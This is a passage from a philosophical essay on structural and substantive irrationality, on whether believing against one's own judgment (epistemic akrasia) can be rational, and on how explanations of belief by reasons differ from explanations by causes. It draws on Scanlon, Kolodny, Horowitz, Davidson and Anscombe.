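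Cassam would probably compare the man with the bread to a poor logician, whose fallacious arguments are open to rational criticism but, in Cassam's view, not irrational. That is believable about a student who makes a slip in a proof, but much harder to believe about this man. If the strict sense of "irrational" doesn't apply to him, that is a good reason to think the word has another sense.

### Two kinds of irrationality

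In 1998 Scanlon treated irrationality as consisting entirely of attitudes that don't fit together. In *Structural Irrationality*, Scanlon (2007) called this fault "structural" irrationality, which leaves room for another kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was probably the first use of the term in its current meaning. Philosophers now contrast structural irrationality with substantive irrationality, which is a failure to respond correctly to reasons, such as the evidence that astrology doesn't work.

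Fogal and Worsnip think there are two kinds of irrationality, and they argue for this mainly by counting mistakes. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. He has no good evidence that he is Superman, so he is already irrational in one respect. If he has also tried to fly several times without success, and believes that he can't, he seems to have made a further mistake, because his beliefs can't all be true. This mistake can't be a failure to respond to his evidence, since his evidence that he can't fly is excellent.

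Tom's brother Tim also believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but unlike Tom he concludes that he himself can fly. Tim has more beliefs that go against the evidence than Tom does, and in that way he is less rational. But his beliefs fit together and Tom's don't, so in another way he is more rational. It is hard to see how both could be true if there is only one kind of rationality.

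Structural irrationality covers more than a clash with one's own judgment about reasons. Tom may never have compared his beliefs, in which case he doesn't judge that there is decisive reason to give any of them up. Some examples involve preferences rather than beliefs. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea has preferences that conflict, whatever she thinks about her reasons for them. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't makes a similar mistake. Scanlon's 1998 definition may therefore be too narrow even as an account of how attitudes can conflict, although he offered it only as the clearest kind of case.

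A wider definition could overturn Cassam's verdict on the bat and the ball. The man who says ten cents also believes what the puzzle told him about the prices, so his beliefs are as inconsistent as Tom's. Some philosophers avoid calling him irrational by saying that inconsistent beliefs are irrational only if the person recognizes the inconsistency. Even that definition may count too many people as irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an author who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. She knows that her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems quite sensible.

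Ralph Wedgwood thinks the distinction between the two kinds does not hold. In his view, a person's evidence depends on her state of mind, so believing against the evidence is itself a kind of clash between mental states. For instance, the man in the garage has an experience of smelling petrol, which clashes with his belief that he is holding a gin and tonic.

Fogal and Worsnip reply with an example set in August 2020, in which two people are each 95% confident that Joe Biden will win the American presidential election. Both are more confident than their evidence justifies. The first overestimates the strength of the polls and other evidence. The second judges that the evidence does not support so much confidence, but is 95% confident anyway, so only she is going against her own view of the evidence. One could stretch the word "incoherent" to cover both people, but we would then need another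 word for the conflict between her confidence and her own judgment.

Philosophers also disagree about what coherence requires of someone like Oliver. Cassam considers Sebastian Rödl's principle that anyone who believes a claim ought rationally to believe what follows from it. If Oliver's conclusion follows from his premise, it seems he ought to believe that explosives brought down the towers. Cassam answers that Oliver shouldn't believe the premise, and so shouldn't believe what he infers from it.

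Philosophers distinguish two readings of structural requirements. On a *narrow-scope* reading, if Oliver believes the premise, rationality requires him to believe the conclusion. On a *wide-scope* reading, rationality requires him not to combine believing the premise with rejecting the conclusion, and he can meet this requirement just as well by giving up the premise. John Broome, who favors the wide-scope reading, has pointed out that if merely believing something gave a person reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would be a reason for itself, because every claim follows from itself.

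The case of the missing brother raises a problem for the wide-scope reading. The woman could remove the clash by giving up her belief that he is alive, or by deciding that the coastguard's evidence was weak after all, just because she can't stop believing. Narrow-scope theorists say that these are not equally rational, since attitudes should follow judgment and not the reverse. Many of their opponents agree that the second way is worse, but explain this by a separate rule about what one may base a judgment on.

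### Can one kind explain the other?

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord think that being rational means responding to the reasons our evidence gives us, so they have to explain why incoherence is irrational. They argue that incoherent attitudes can never all have enough support. For example, no body of evidence could sufficiently support both the belief that the 8:15 train will run and the belief that it won't. So we can tell that anyone who believes both has responded wrongly to her evidence, even if we don't know what that evidence is.

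This works well for contradictory beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where it seems to fail. Suppose you have enough reason to go to the supermarket today but would be equally justified in staying at home. You intend to go, and you know you must get on your bike now to get there, but you do not intend to get on your bike. Your reasons allow you to intend the trip and also allow you not to intend the bike ride, but the combination is irrational.

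A similar problem arises for degrees of confidence. Suppose the evidence is vague enough to permit you to be 60% or 61% confident that it will rain. It then also permits you to be 40% or 39% confident that it won't. If you are 61% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain, the evidence permits each figure, but they add up to 101%.

Lord suggests that deciding to go to the supermarket gives you a new reason to get on your bike. Kiesewetter says that you have reason to drop an intention you won't carry out, because keeping it tends to waste time and effort. One can answer the rain example by denying that the same evidence ever permits two different levels of confidence. These replies may succeed, but each depends on a further claim about reasons, which a person could reasonably doubt, whereas someone who intends to go but won't get on the bike is obviously being irrational.

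Fogal and Worsnip add that the theory undercounts Tom's mistakes. It implies that at least one of his beliefs must lack support, and his belief that he is Superman does. But we knew this before we learned that he also thinks he can't fly, and that second belief is well supported. So if believing against the evidence is the only fault, Tom has made only one mistake.

They acknowledge, however, that a modified version of the theory would avoid this objection. On this version, having a set of attitudes that *couldn't* all be supported is a separate fault from having an unsupported attitude. Tom would then have both faults, while Tim would only have unsupported beliefs. The modified theory therefore includes two kinds of irrationality and explains the structural kind in terms of the substantive kind. Whether that explanation is right depends largely on cases like the bike.

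The case of the missing brother raises another difficulty for it. Either the woman's evidence doesn't support her belief that he is alive, or she is presumably mistaken in judging that it doesn't, so one of these attitudes seems to lack support. But some philosophers think a person can have good evidence for a belief and also misleading evidence that her evidence is bad. In that case, they think, it can be rational for her to hold a belief she thinks she shouldn't.

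### How much of this is about a word?

Broome goes further than Scanlon did in 1998, claiming that "rational" *never* means responding well to reasons in ordinary English, and that philosophers invented this sense. Fogal and Worsnip point out that he uses this sense himself while arguing for his claim, when he asks us to suppose that there is "nothing irrational" about a woman's false belief because good but misleading evidence supports it. Fogal and Worsnip also observe that people who call a flat-earther irrational needn't mean that her beliefs are inconsistent. This seems right, and it is enough to show that Scanlon's sense isn't the only one in ordinary use.

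Ordinary usage doesn't entirely support Parfit either. People often call a phobia an irrational fear, even when the person who has it knows that spiders are harmless and is doing everything she can to get over it. They mean that she is afraid of something she knows she needn't fear, which is very close to what Scanlon means. They don't mean that she is stupid or deserves strong criticism.

Cassam quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who disliked hearing that his research had shown people to be irrational. For Kahneman the word suggested impulsiveness, emotion and "a stubborn resistance to reasonable argument". Cassam agrees that humans in general don't deserve the description. But stubborn resistance to argument fits Oliver much better than it fits the woman waiting for her brother, since she accepts every word of the coastguard's report.

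The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the view that rationality is just coherence is much more popular among philosophers who write about ethics and action than among epistemologists, most of whom take it for granted that ignoring one's evidence is irrational.

Scanlon also had other words for what is wrong with people like Oliver. Macleod (2001), in *Making Moral Judgements and Giving Reasons*, notes that on Scanlon's view someone who fails to recognize a sound reason has a rational failing, and may be unreasonable or insensitive, even if she isn't irrational. As Adams explains, when Scanlon calls something reasonable, he is making a claim about what the relevant reasons, properly understood, support. That is roughly what Fogal and Worsnip mean by substantive rationality, which they also call "reasonableness". So Scanlon could call Oliver unreasonable, Fogal and Worsnip could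 call him substantively irrational, and their disagreement would be almost entirely about which word to use.

Even if philosophers agreed on what "irrational" means, they would still disagree about whether incoherence is a fault in itself or only a sign that some attitude lacks support. They would also disagree about whether a person may restore coherence by changing her judgment to suit her belief.

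The difference between the two faults also matters to anyone who wants to change another person's mind. One could still argue with Oliver by showing him that the people who run the websites have no expertise, or that engineers with no connection to the government reached the same conclusion as the official study. More argument, such as going through the coastguard's findings again, would not change the woman's mind, because she already agrees that the evidence is against her.

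## Is it always irrational to believe against one's own judgment?

The woman believes that her brother is alive even though she thinks she ought to stop believing it. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*. *Akrasia* is Greek for weakness of will, as when someone lights a cigarette while thinking that he shouldn't. According to *Disclaiming Epistemic Akrasia* (Campos, 2020), philosophers have discussed epistemic akrasia a great deal since Amélie Rorty published "Akratic Believers" in 1983.

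*The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) defines two forms of epistemic akrasia. A person is akratic if she believes something that she believes rationality forbids her to believe, or if she doesn't believe something that she thinks rationality requires her to believe. As an example of the second form, a nervous passenger who has studied the accident statistics might think he ought to believe that his flight will land safely, but be unable to believe it.

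Both people are irrational by Scanlon's definition, since their beliefs don't conform to their own judgment. But some philosophers doubt that anyone can believe something against their own judgment, and others think that doing so is sometimes rational.

### Can it happen?

Suppose a friend asks the woman whether she believes her brother is alive. People usually answer such a question by considering whether the thing is true, and here the relevant evidence is the coastguard's. If she judges that this evidence shows he drowned, she seems to have thereby concluded that he drowned. She could not then also believe that he is alive, and what looks like that belief would be a hope or a recurring thought.

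The smoker's case seems different because two things attract him. He thinks his health matters more than the pleasure of a cigarette, but smoking would still give him that pleasure. The woman has only evidence to go on, so once she has decided that the evidence for her brother's survival is outweighed, she has no other support for believing in it.

However, grief, fear and habit can all sustain a belief, whether or not they count in its favor. "The evidence shows that he drowned" and "he drowned" are also different claims. Accepting the first normally leads a person to accept the second, but people can fail to take that further step. The woman renews the lease on her brother's flat. If she tells the coastguard on the same afternoon that his report is beyond dispute, it is hard to maintain that she merely hopes her brother is alive.

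Some people who seem to believe against their own judgment may instead be changing their minds several times a day, never holding the belief and condemning it at the same moment. A skeptic could say this of everyone who seems to believe this way, but would need a better reason than that the state is strange.

In a chapter called *Epistemic Akrasia*, David Owens takes a middle position. He argues that a person's beliefs can conflict with her judgment about what it would be reasonable to believe, but that she can't freely and deliberately form such a belief. Believing differs from guessing in this way. If someone asks you how many coins are in a jar, you can simply decide to guess 300, but you can't simply decide to believe it. Since Owens reserves the name "epistemic akrasia" for beliefs formed freely, he concludes that it doesn't exist. The definition above doesn't require the belief to be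 formed freely, so the conflicts he accepts do count as epistemic akrasia under it.

Antill (2019) explains in *Agency, Akrasia, and the Normative Environment* that some philosophers have inferred from the supposed absence of epistemic akrasia that we don't exercise agency over our beliefs as we do over our actions. Antill rejects this inference. We don't need to settle that dispute to decide whether the woman is irrational, because Scanlon's definition also applies to fears, and nobody chooses to be afraid of spiders.

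Alex Worsnip's theory of incoherence helps explain why clear cases are rare. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink 2023) summarizes the theory as holding that attitudes are incoherent if a person is disposed to give up at least one of them when she becomes aware that she holds them together. Such a disposition can be strong without being irresistible. Worsnip says this about smokers and others who knowingly act against their judgment, and the same could be true of the woman, whose grief keeps her from giving up a belief she would otherwise drop at once.

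### Why it seems irrational

The remark "It's raining, but it's irrational for me to believe that it's raining" resembles G. E. Moore's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is," which could well be true but is absurd to say. Many philosophers think such remarks sound odd because nobody could rationally believe them.

Hawthorne and colleagues reply that some things are odd to say but reasonable to believe. You might rationally believe that a colleague is insincere and that you would never say so. But if you announced, "He's insincere, but I would never say so," you would refute yourself. They also suggest that we hold assertions to a higher standard than beliefs. For example, "The train leaves at noon, though I'm not certain" sounds worse than "Sally believes the train leaves at noon, though she isn't certain."

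These replies weaken the argument. But the woman's state of mind seems odd even if she never mentions it, so the rules of assertion can't fully explain the oddness.

Another argument starts from knowledge. Assume that knowing something requires believing it rationally. Then nobody can know both that it is raining and that it isn't rational for her to believe that it is, because if she knew the first, the second would be false. If we also assume that we can rationally believe only what we could know, then nobody can rationally believe both things together. But that second assumption is doubtful. Someone with one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery can be very confident both that she will lose and that she doesn't know she will lose. Her confidence is entirely reasonable, even though she couldn't know both things, because if she knew the first, the second would be false.

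Sophie Horowitz (2014) asks instead what an akratic person would have to think about herself. In an example of hers that Hawthorne and colleagues discuss, Sam, a police detective, stays up late going through the evidence about a jewel theft and concludes that Lucy is the thief. He has read the evidence correctly. But his partner, Alex, whom he rationally trusts, tells him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy on nine of the last ten occasions, and that he is almost always wrong about what the evidence supports.

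Suppose Sam, a detective, remains convinced that Lucy did it while also believing that his evidence points away from her. He could then conclude that his evidence is misleading. He would also have to conclude that he was lucky to have arrived at the truth in spite of it. This would be a very strange thing for a detective to think, since that evidence is all he has to go on.

Horowitz's argument requires Sam to combine his two beliefs, which isn't always rational. If you are 60% confident of each of two claims, you might be only 20% confident that both are true. The argument also requires Sam to know what he believes. Someone who doesn't realize she has a belief can't conclude that she was lucky to form it.

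Neither reply defends Sam, who is fully aware of his belief about Lucy and very confident of it. His reasoning was his only way of reaching the conclusion that Lucy is guilty, so when he learns how unreliable it is, he gets a reason to doubt *her guilt*, as well as a reason to doubt that he read the evidence correctly. The simpler explanation of his mistake is therefore that he is ignoring evidence about Lucy if he stays just as confident.

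This fits a view David Christensen defends in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022). He agrees that typical akratic beliefs are irrational, but thinks that akrasia itself isn't the deeper explanation, and that akrasia is rational in certain cases.

Hawthorne and colleagues take no position on Sam's case as Horowitz describes it, but they offer a version in which they think he could be rational. Sam remembers that nine of the ten suspects have alibis and that Lucy doesn't. Alex warns Sam that he mixes up who has an alibi about half the time. They argue that this general warning doesn't count against any particular memory, so Sam may still know that each of the nine has an alibi, even if he should now doubt that he knows it. Their confidence is hard to share, because if Sam mixes up alibis half the time, there seems to be a good chance that he has done so here and that somebody else has no alibi.

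### Are mistakes about rationality irrational?

Michael Titelbaum (2015) condemns all akratic beliefs on different grounds. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, he defends what he calls the Fixed Point Thesis, that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." If he is right, anyone who believes something she thinks rationality forbids her to believe is irrational. Either the belief is irrational, as she thinks, or she is mistaken about what rationality requires, and that mistake is itself irrational.

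However, Titelbaum argues from the principle that akrasia is irrational to the thesis, rather than the reverse. Such an argument works roughly as follows. If the evidence at a trial required a juror to believe that the defendant is guilty, but also allowed her to think that she is forbidden to believe it, a fully rational juror could have both attitudes. She would then be akratic, but according to the principle, no rational person can be. So the evidence can't have allowed her to be wrong about what rationality requires.

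This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle. The thesis would need other support, possibly from the comparison with logic that inspired it. Formal theories of belief often assume that an ideally rational person makes no logical mistakes, and one might think that she makes no mistakes about rationality either.

Hawthorne and colleagues point out that the thesis needs restricting, as Titelbaum recognizes. Suppose you know that Anya is rational to believe something. You see her identical twin across the street, mistake the twin for Anya, and conclude that the woman you see is rational to believe it. You may be wrong about what rationality permits the twin to believe, but only because you don't know that Anya has a twin. Titelbaum therefore applies the thesis only to claims about rationality that a person could in principle settle by thought alone.

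Even then, it isn't clear why rationality should be a special subject. Most of us would be rational to accept a false mathematical claim if an eminent mathematician assured us that she had proved it. It seems just as rational to accept a false claim about rationality from an eminent epistemologist. Titelbaum accepts the surprising consequence that a person's total evidence about what rationality requires can never be misleading.

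The thesis also misidentifies what makes the juror irrational. It implies that she is already irrational when she forms her mistaken view about what she may believe, before she has any belief about the defendant. If she then comes to believe he is guilty, as the evidence requires, she should if anything become *more* rational. But critics of akrasia thought it was irrational to hold both attitudes together.

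### An oracle and a skeptic

Hawthorne and colleagues describe several people who are akratic but don't seem irrational. In one example, an oracle tells you that whatever attitude you have to a certain claim is the right one. If you believe the claim, rationality requires you to believe it, and if you don't, rationality forbids you to.

For example, suppose a shopkeeper hears this about the claim that her assistant is honest. She is relieved, because she thinks she believes the claim, and so thinks she is required to believe it. But she counts the till every time he leaves and never lets him lock up, so in fact she doesn't believe it. She is therefore akratic, since she lacks a belief that she thinks she is required to have.

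She hasn't gone against her judgment in any way she could notice. She thinks she has the attitude she ought to have, but she is mistaken about her own mind. By Scanlon's definition she would be irrational, because her attitudes don't conform to her judgment. So the definition seems to need a condition that the person is aware of the conflict or could easily become aware of it.

The other example is about a false theory. The philosopher Peter Unger wrote a book arguing that nobody knows anything. Suppose a student reasonably trusts him and accepts his claims that a belief is rational only if there are reasons for it, that only something known can be a reason, and that knowledge is impossible. She concludes that none of her beliefs is rational. But she still believes that it is raining and that her bus leaves at nine, and if Unger is wrong, many such beliefs are rational. Hawthorne and colleagues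 think that her only mistake is about epistemology.

The student's theory gives her no special reason to give up her belief about the bus, because she thinks no belief is rational, not even her belief in the theory. This is a reply to the objection that she ought to follow her theory and stop believing things. She may think her beliefs have some lesser merit, and that this is the best anyone can hope for.

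This makes the student different from the woman with the missing brother, who thinks she should give up a belief. The student thinks her beliefs lack a status she calls "rationality", but she needn't think she should give any of them up. If we read Scanlon's definition as requiring a judgment that the reasons count decisively against a belief, it arguably doesn't apply to her. The example is therefore a better objection to the general claim that one can't rationally think one's own belief irrational than it is to Scanlon.

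A similar example is harder to dismiss in this way. You read Timothy Williamson and become convinced that you shouldn't believe anything you don't know. You believe that your lottery ticket will lose, but you know that you don't *know* it will, so you think you ought not to believe it. Suppose that Williamson is wrong, and that you should believe it. Here you do judge that you should give up a particular belief, and you could suspend judgment instead.

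Hawthorne and colleagues imagine you reasoning that the theory might be wrong, and that if it is right, you shouldn't believe it either, since you don't know that it is true. If you gave up both the theory and your belief that the ticket will lose, you would have plenty of evidence that the ticket will lose and no theory on which you should ignore that evidence. You would probably start to think that you *ought* to believe the ticket will lose, and not believing it would then be akratic too. This explains why you might hesitate to act on the theory. But the more you hesitate, the less it seems that you have really judged that you ought to drop the belief.

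### The dartboard

Horowitz herself accepts that akrasia can be rational in some unusual cases, one of which she adapts from Williamson. You throw a dart at a large, blank, magnetic board, where it can land only on the points of a one-inch grid. Your eyesight is good enough to rule out every point more than an inch from where the dart is, but not to tell the right point from its four nearest neighbors.

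The dart lands at the point ⟨3,3⟩. Your evidence leaves open that point, which we can call the center, and its four neighbors, ⟨3,2⟩, ⟨2,3⟩, ⟨4,3⟩ and ⟨3,4⟩. As far as you can tell, all five are equally likely. Let *Ring* be the claim that the dart hit one of the four neighbors. Ring is true at four of the five open points, so you should be 0.8 confident of it.

If the dart had landed on one of those neighbors, such as ⟨3,2⟩, your evidence would have left open ⟨3,2⟩ and the four points around it: ⟨3,1⟩, ⟨2,2⟩, ⟨4,2⟩ and ⟨3,3⟩. Of these five points, only ⟨3,2⟩ belongs to the ring around ⟨3,3⟩, so your evidence would have supported Ring to degree 0.2. The same is true of the other three neighbors.

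You are 0.8 confident that the dart is at one of the neighbors, and at any neighbor your evidence supports Ring only to degree 0.2. So you should be 0.8 confident of Ring, and also 0.8 confident that your evidence supports Ring only to degree 0.2. Your best estimate of the support for Ring, averaged over the possibilities, is (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32. You are far more confident than you think your evidence probably warrants, yet you have responded to your evidence correctly.

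The example works only if you can't tell exactly which points your evidence rules out. Your evidence would leave open exactly those five points only if the dart were at the center. So if you knew which points were left open, you could work out that the dart was at the center, which would make Ring false. The example therefore depends on denying that whenever you know something, you know that you know it. Williamson has argued at length against this principle, but philosophers who still defend it can reject the example.

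Horowitz thinks akrasia is rational in the dartboard case because the evidence is misleading in a predictable way. Among the five points where the dart could have landed, the evidence supports Ring when Ring is false and counts against it when it is true. Ordinary evidence usually points to the truth. When a detective's evidence points to a suspect, that suspect is usually guilty, so Sam can't defend himself by citing the dartboard case.

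Hawthorne and colleagues reply with a case in which the evidence mostly favors the truth. A pointer can point to any of 100 numbers arranged in a circle, and you can tell where it is to within two places. It points to 10, so your evidence leaves open 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The claim that it points to 8, 10, 12 or 14 is true at three of these five numbers, so it is 60% likely. But if the pointer were at 8, 9 or 11, the claim would be only 40% likely on your evidence. So it is also 60% likely that your evidence makes the claim unlikely. Yet your evidence would favor the truth about the claim at four of the five numbers, all except 8.

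This answers Horowitz's explanation, but 60% confidence is far from conviction. You would also be only 20% confident that the claim is both true and unlikely on your evidence, since that happens only at 8. So you wouldn't have to think you had probably been lucky, which is what made Sam's position so strange.

Your confidence can be much higher if your eyesight varies with the pointer's position. Suppose that when the pointer is at 15, you can tell that it is at 14, 15 or 16, but when it is anywhere else, you can rule out only the number directly opposite. If the pointer is in fact at 15, you are certain that it is at 14, 15 or 16. But if it were at 14 or 16, your evidence would leave 99 numbers open and make this claim only about 3% likely. So you should be certain of the claim and also two-thirds confident that your evidence makes it about 3% likely.

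Hawthorne and colleagues take such models as evidence that rational akrasia isn't confined to a few eccentric cases. Someone could instead take this model as a sign that something is wrong with its assumptions. A person who is certain where the pointer is, but thinks she probably has almost no evidence about it, sounds a lot like the detective. The original dartboard is more convincing, because it is easier to believe that a person could be slightly unsure what she can see.

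### Which attitude should give way?

Those who think akrasia is irrational disagree about how a person should resolve it. On the wide-scope view, she can drop either the belief or her judgment against it, but on the narrow-scope view, she has to drop the belief.

The narrow view leads to sensible advice for the woman, but it has an unpleasant consequence when someone's judgment is bad. The man who thinks his bread will poison him because bread has always nourished him judges that he ought to believe this. According to the narrow view, rationality therefore requires him to believe it, so his foolish judgment appears to make a foolish belief rational.

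The same problem arises for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, and believes that this means using a cleaver. Jo would be incoherent not to intend to use one. But it would be absurd to conclude that Jo has a strong reason to use a cleaver, as if people could create reasons for horrible acts just by adopting horrible aims. Philosophers call this supposed creation of reasons *bootstrapping*.

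The wide view avoids bootstrapping, because the man can comply by giving up his bad judgment, and Jo can comply by giving up the murder. But it would also let the woman comply by talking herself into doubting the coastguard.

Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, argues that both sides are partly right. On this view, any move from incoherence to coherence is an improvement, but some moves are better than others, just as winning a match is good for a team's reputation and winning it spectacularly is better. The woman would therefore make some progress if she decided that the coastguard's evidence was weak, and more if she accepted that her brother had drowned. That seems right about coherence, but it would be odd to call the first change progress overall, since she would have replaced a correct view of the evidence with an incorrect one.

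Niko Kolodny, who defends the narrow view, bases his case on how people can reason. The woman can reason from "the evidence shows that he drowned" to giving up her belief that he is alive, but if she has nothing else to support that belief, she can't sensibly reason from it to "the coastguard's evidence must be weak".

Hinchman (2017) replies that a person's failure to follow her own judgment about what to do can sometimes be a basis for abandoning that judgment. If you judge that you should accept a job but can't bring yourself to sign the contract, your reluctance might lead you to reconsider. Something similar could happen with belief. An experienced doctor who thinks that the test results clear her patient, but can't stop believing that he is ill, may have noticed something that she hasn't yet put into words. She would be wise to examine him again before deciding which attitude to give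 up. The woman has no comparable expertise about shipwrecks, and her love for her brother easily explains her reluctance.

### Is there any reason to be coherent?

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny argued that we have no reason to obey requirements like these, at least not just because they are requirements of rationality.

If the evidence shows that the woman's brother drowned, that evidence gives her a reason to give up her belief. If the evidence is weak, she has a reason to give up her judgment about it. It doesn't seem to help in either case to add that her attitudes clash. Following the narrow requirement would sometimes even be a mistake. For example, a clever but mistaken friend might persuade a geologist that she ought not to believe that the earth is billions of years old. If she goes on believing it anyway, she is incoherent, but she has kept a true belief for which she has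 excellent evidence.

Kolodny also has to explain why such requirements *seem* to have authority over us. He says this is because of how things look to the person subject to them. The woman judges that she has decisive reason to give up her belief, so she feels some pressure to give it up. But the pressure comes from the reasons she thinks she has. If her judgment is mistaken, those reasons don't exist, and the requirement gives her no others.

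Coherence is generally useful, since a person who constantly ignored her own judgment would get very little done. That is a reason to be coherent in general, but it doesn't follow that there is a reason to be coherent on every occasion, and the geologist does better by not following her judgment this time.

Incoherence can still be a useful warning. In a later paper, Kolodny argued that someone who believes both a claim and its opposite is always in a position to know that at least one of these beliefs lacks sufficient reason, whereas a person who is coherent but mistaken may have no such clue. The shopkeeper's case shows that this is too optimistic, because people don't always know what they believe. But when they do, a clash gives them reason to check both attitudes, even if it doesn't show which one to drop.

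### What is left of the strict sense

Scanlon's 1998 account can survive Kolodny's argument. Calling the woman irrational describes how her belief relates to her own judgment, and needn't imply that she has any reason to give up the belief beyond the coastguard's evidence. Similarly, we can say that a chess player's move ruined her plan without implying that the plan was good.

The claim that believing against one's own judgment is *always* irrational is harder to defend. The shopkeeper case is a clear exception, and the dartboard case is probably another, at least for degrees of confidence. A more defensible claim would apply only to a person who knows what she believes, judges that she should give up that belief, and has no rational explanation of why she should keep it.

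Hawthorne and colleagues suspect that even a qualified claim like this will not save the general idea. They imagine Di, a philosopher who has concluded after careful study that a few contradictions are true. She believes that the sentence "This sentence is not true" both is and isn't true. Even John Broome, a leading defender of coherence requirements, makes an exception for people who believe a particular claim is special in this way. Hawthorne and colleagues argue that if we allow this exception, a person could make almost any combination of attitudes coherent by adding a suitable belief.

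They may be right that no combination of attitudes is irrational regardless of what else a person thinks. But most people who believe against their own judgment have no such further belief. The woman doesn't think her brother's case is special or the coastguard's evidence is misleading. If asked why she still believes he is alive, she could not defend the belief, though she might be able to explain at length why she can't give it up.

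## How does explaining a belief by its holder's reasons differ from explaining it by its causes?

The woman whose brother disappeared at sea might say that she can't stop believing he is alive because she loves him too much. Her love may explain her belief, but she isn't offering it as evidence that he survived. Mara also says "because" when she explains why she expects Zoe, but she is citing Zoe's promise to come as evidence that Zoe will arrive.

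Philosophers call Mara's answer a *rationalizing explanation*, meaning one that explains a belief by the considerations its holder took to support it. The term doesn't imply that the holder made up an excuse afterwards, as "rationalizing" often does in everyday English. The woman gives a *non-rationalizing explanation*, because she doesn't treat her love as support for her belief.

### The parts of a rationalizing explanation

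In Mara's explanation, she accepts the premise that Zoe promised to come, sees the promise as a sign that Zoe will come, and concludes that she will. The promise couldn't be Mara's reason if she had never heard about it, or if she had heard about it but thought Zoe's promises were worthless.

When we explain a belief by its holder's reasons, the premise doesn't have to support the conclusion, as long as the believer thinks it does. The man who throws away his bread believes it will poison him, and his reason is that bread has always nourished him. That is a terrible reason, but we can follow his thinking once he has told us his rule.

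Seeing that a premise supports a conclusion is not the same as accepting another premise. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a story about a tortoise who accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion and asks for another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point a person has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise. A child who hears thunder and expects rain can do this without thinking about evidence.

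Unlike a reason, a mere cause doesn't count in favor of what it explains. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, gives the example of an engine that fails because of its faulty construction.

A belief can have a cause that isn't one of its holder's reasons. Suppose a man hits his head and wakes up convinced that he is in Paris. A doctor could explain his belief by the injury, but that wouldn't show us why it makes sense *to him* to think he is in Paris. He couldn't offer the injury in support of his belief, and we couldn't argue with it, because an injury is not reasoning. Suppose instead that he thinks he is in Paris because the street signs are in French. Then we can see why the belief makes sense to him. He can give us this reason himself, and we can reply that Geneva has French street signs too.

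He could still give this explanation if the signs were really in Italian and he had misread them. In another of Hieronymi's examples, Erin leaves a room because she mistakenly thinks a meeting is over. The end of the meeting can't explain why she left, since it hasn't happened, but the fact that she thought the meeting was over can. Similarly, Oliver is wrong that aircraft couldn't have brought down the Twin Towers, but the fact that he believes this can help explain why he thinks explosives did.

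We have to mention what Oliver believes in order to explain his conclusion, but his reason is about aircraft and steel, not his own mind. People do occasionally treat their own beliefs as evidence. For example, a woman who knows that she gets suspicious when she skips her medication might notice that she believes her neighbors are spying on her, and conclude that she must have skipped it.

### Davidson's "because"

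Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the most influential account of explanation by reasons, is about actions. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt in hospital. He is fond of her, and he would also like to inherit her house. Either reason would make sense of the visit, but he may be going only because of the house. Davidson says that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*).

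So an explanation must show that the person acted *because* of what they wanted and believed, not just that the action was reasonable given those attitudes. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, so the man's desire for the house and his belief that a visit would help him get it together caused him to go. Speaks notes that Davidson's main argument was that there is no real alternative.

The argument carries over to belief, although believing something doesn't usually require a desire. Suppose a juror knows the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe, sees that this is evidence against him, and believes he is guilty. She has everything a rationalizing explanation mentions. But she made up her mind when the defendant walked into court, because he looked like her ex-husband, and the fingerprints made no difference to her. It would be false to say that she believes he is guilty because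 of the fingerprints. If Davidson's argument works for belief, this explanation is false because the fingerprint evidence didn't help cause her belief.

Davidson later saw that causation isn't enough either. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber knows he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen and would have made sense of his letting go on purpose, but he didn't do it on purpose. Davidson despaired of saying exactly how reasons have to cause an action to explain it as done for those reasons. Philosophers who try to say what a belief rests on face the same difficulty (see the next section).

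### Can reasons explain without being causes?

Elizabeth Anscombe had already described explanation by reasons differently in *Intention* (1957). In one of her examples, a man is moving his arm up and down. When we ask why, he says he is pumping water, and when we ask why he is doing that, he says he is filling a house's water tank. Each answer tells us more about what he is doing, but neither mentions an earlier event that set his arm in motion.

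The hospital visit is a harder case for this view, because "visiting an aunt he is fond of" and "pleasing an aunt who owns a house" both describe what the nephew is doing. Anscombe could reply that his only aim is to get the house, which would be clear if he went straight home after learning that his aunt had left it to a charity. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, argues that Anscombe and the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright can meet Davidson's challenge.

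Anscombe's account is harder to apply to belief than to action. Filling a tank takes time and has stages, and the man's purpose connects them. The juror isn't doing anything *in order to* believe that the defendant is guilty. We can still ask whether she would change her mind if she learned that the police had planted the fingerprints. But if her belief depends in this way on what she thinks about the fingerprints, those thoughts help to sustain it, which sounds a lot like causing it.

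Jonathan Dancy rejects Davidson's argument more directly. In *Practical Reality* (2000), he says that the reasons for which someone acted are just the considerations in the light of which she acted, and that we don't need causes to explain what is special about them. He even accepts that Erin left because the meeting was over, even though it wasn't. Hieronymi thinks this concedes too much, because it means that something false can explain something that really happened.

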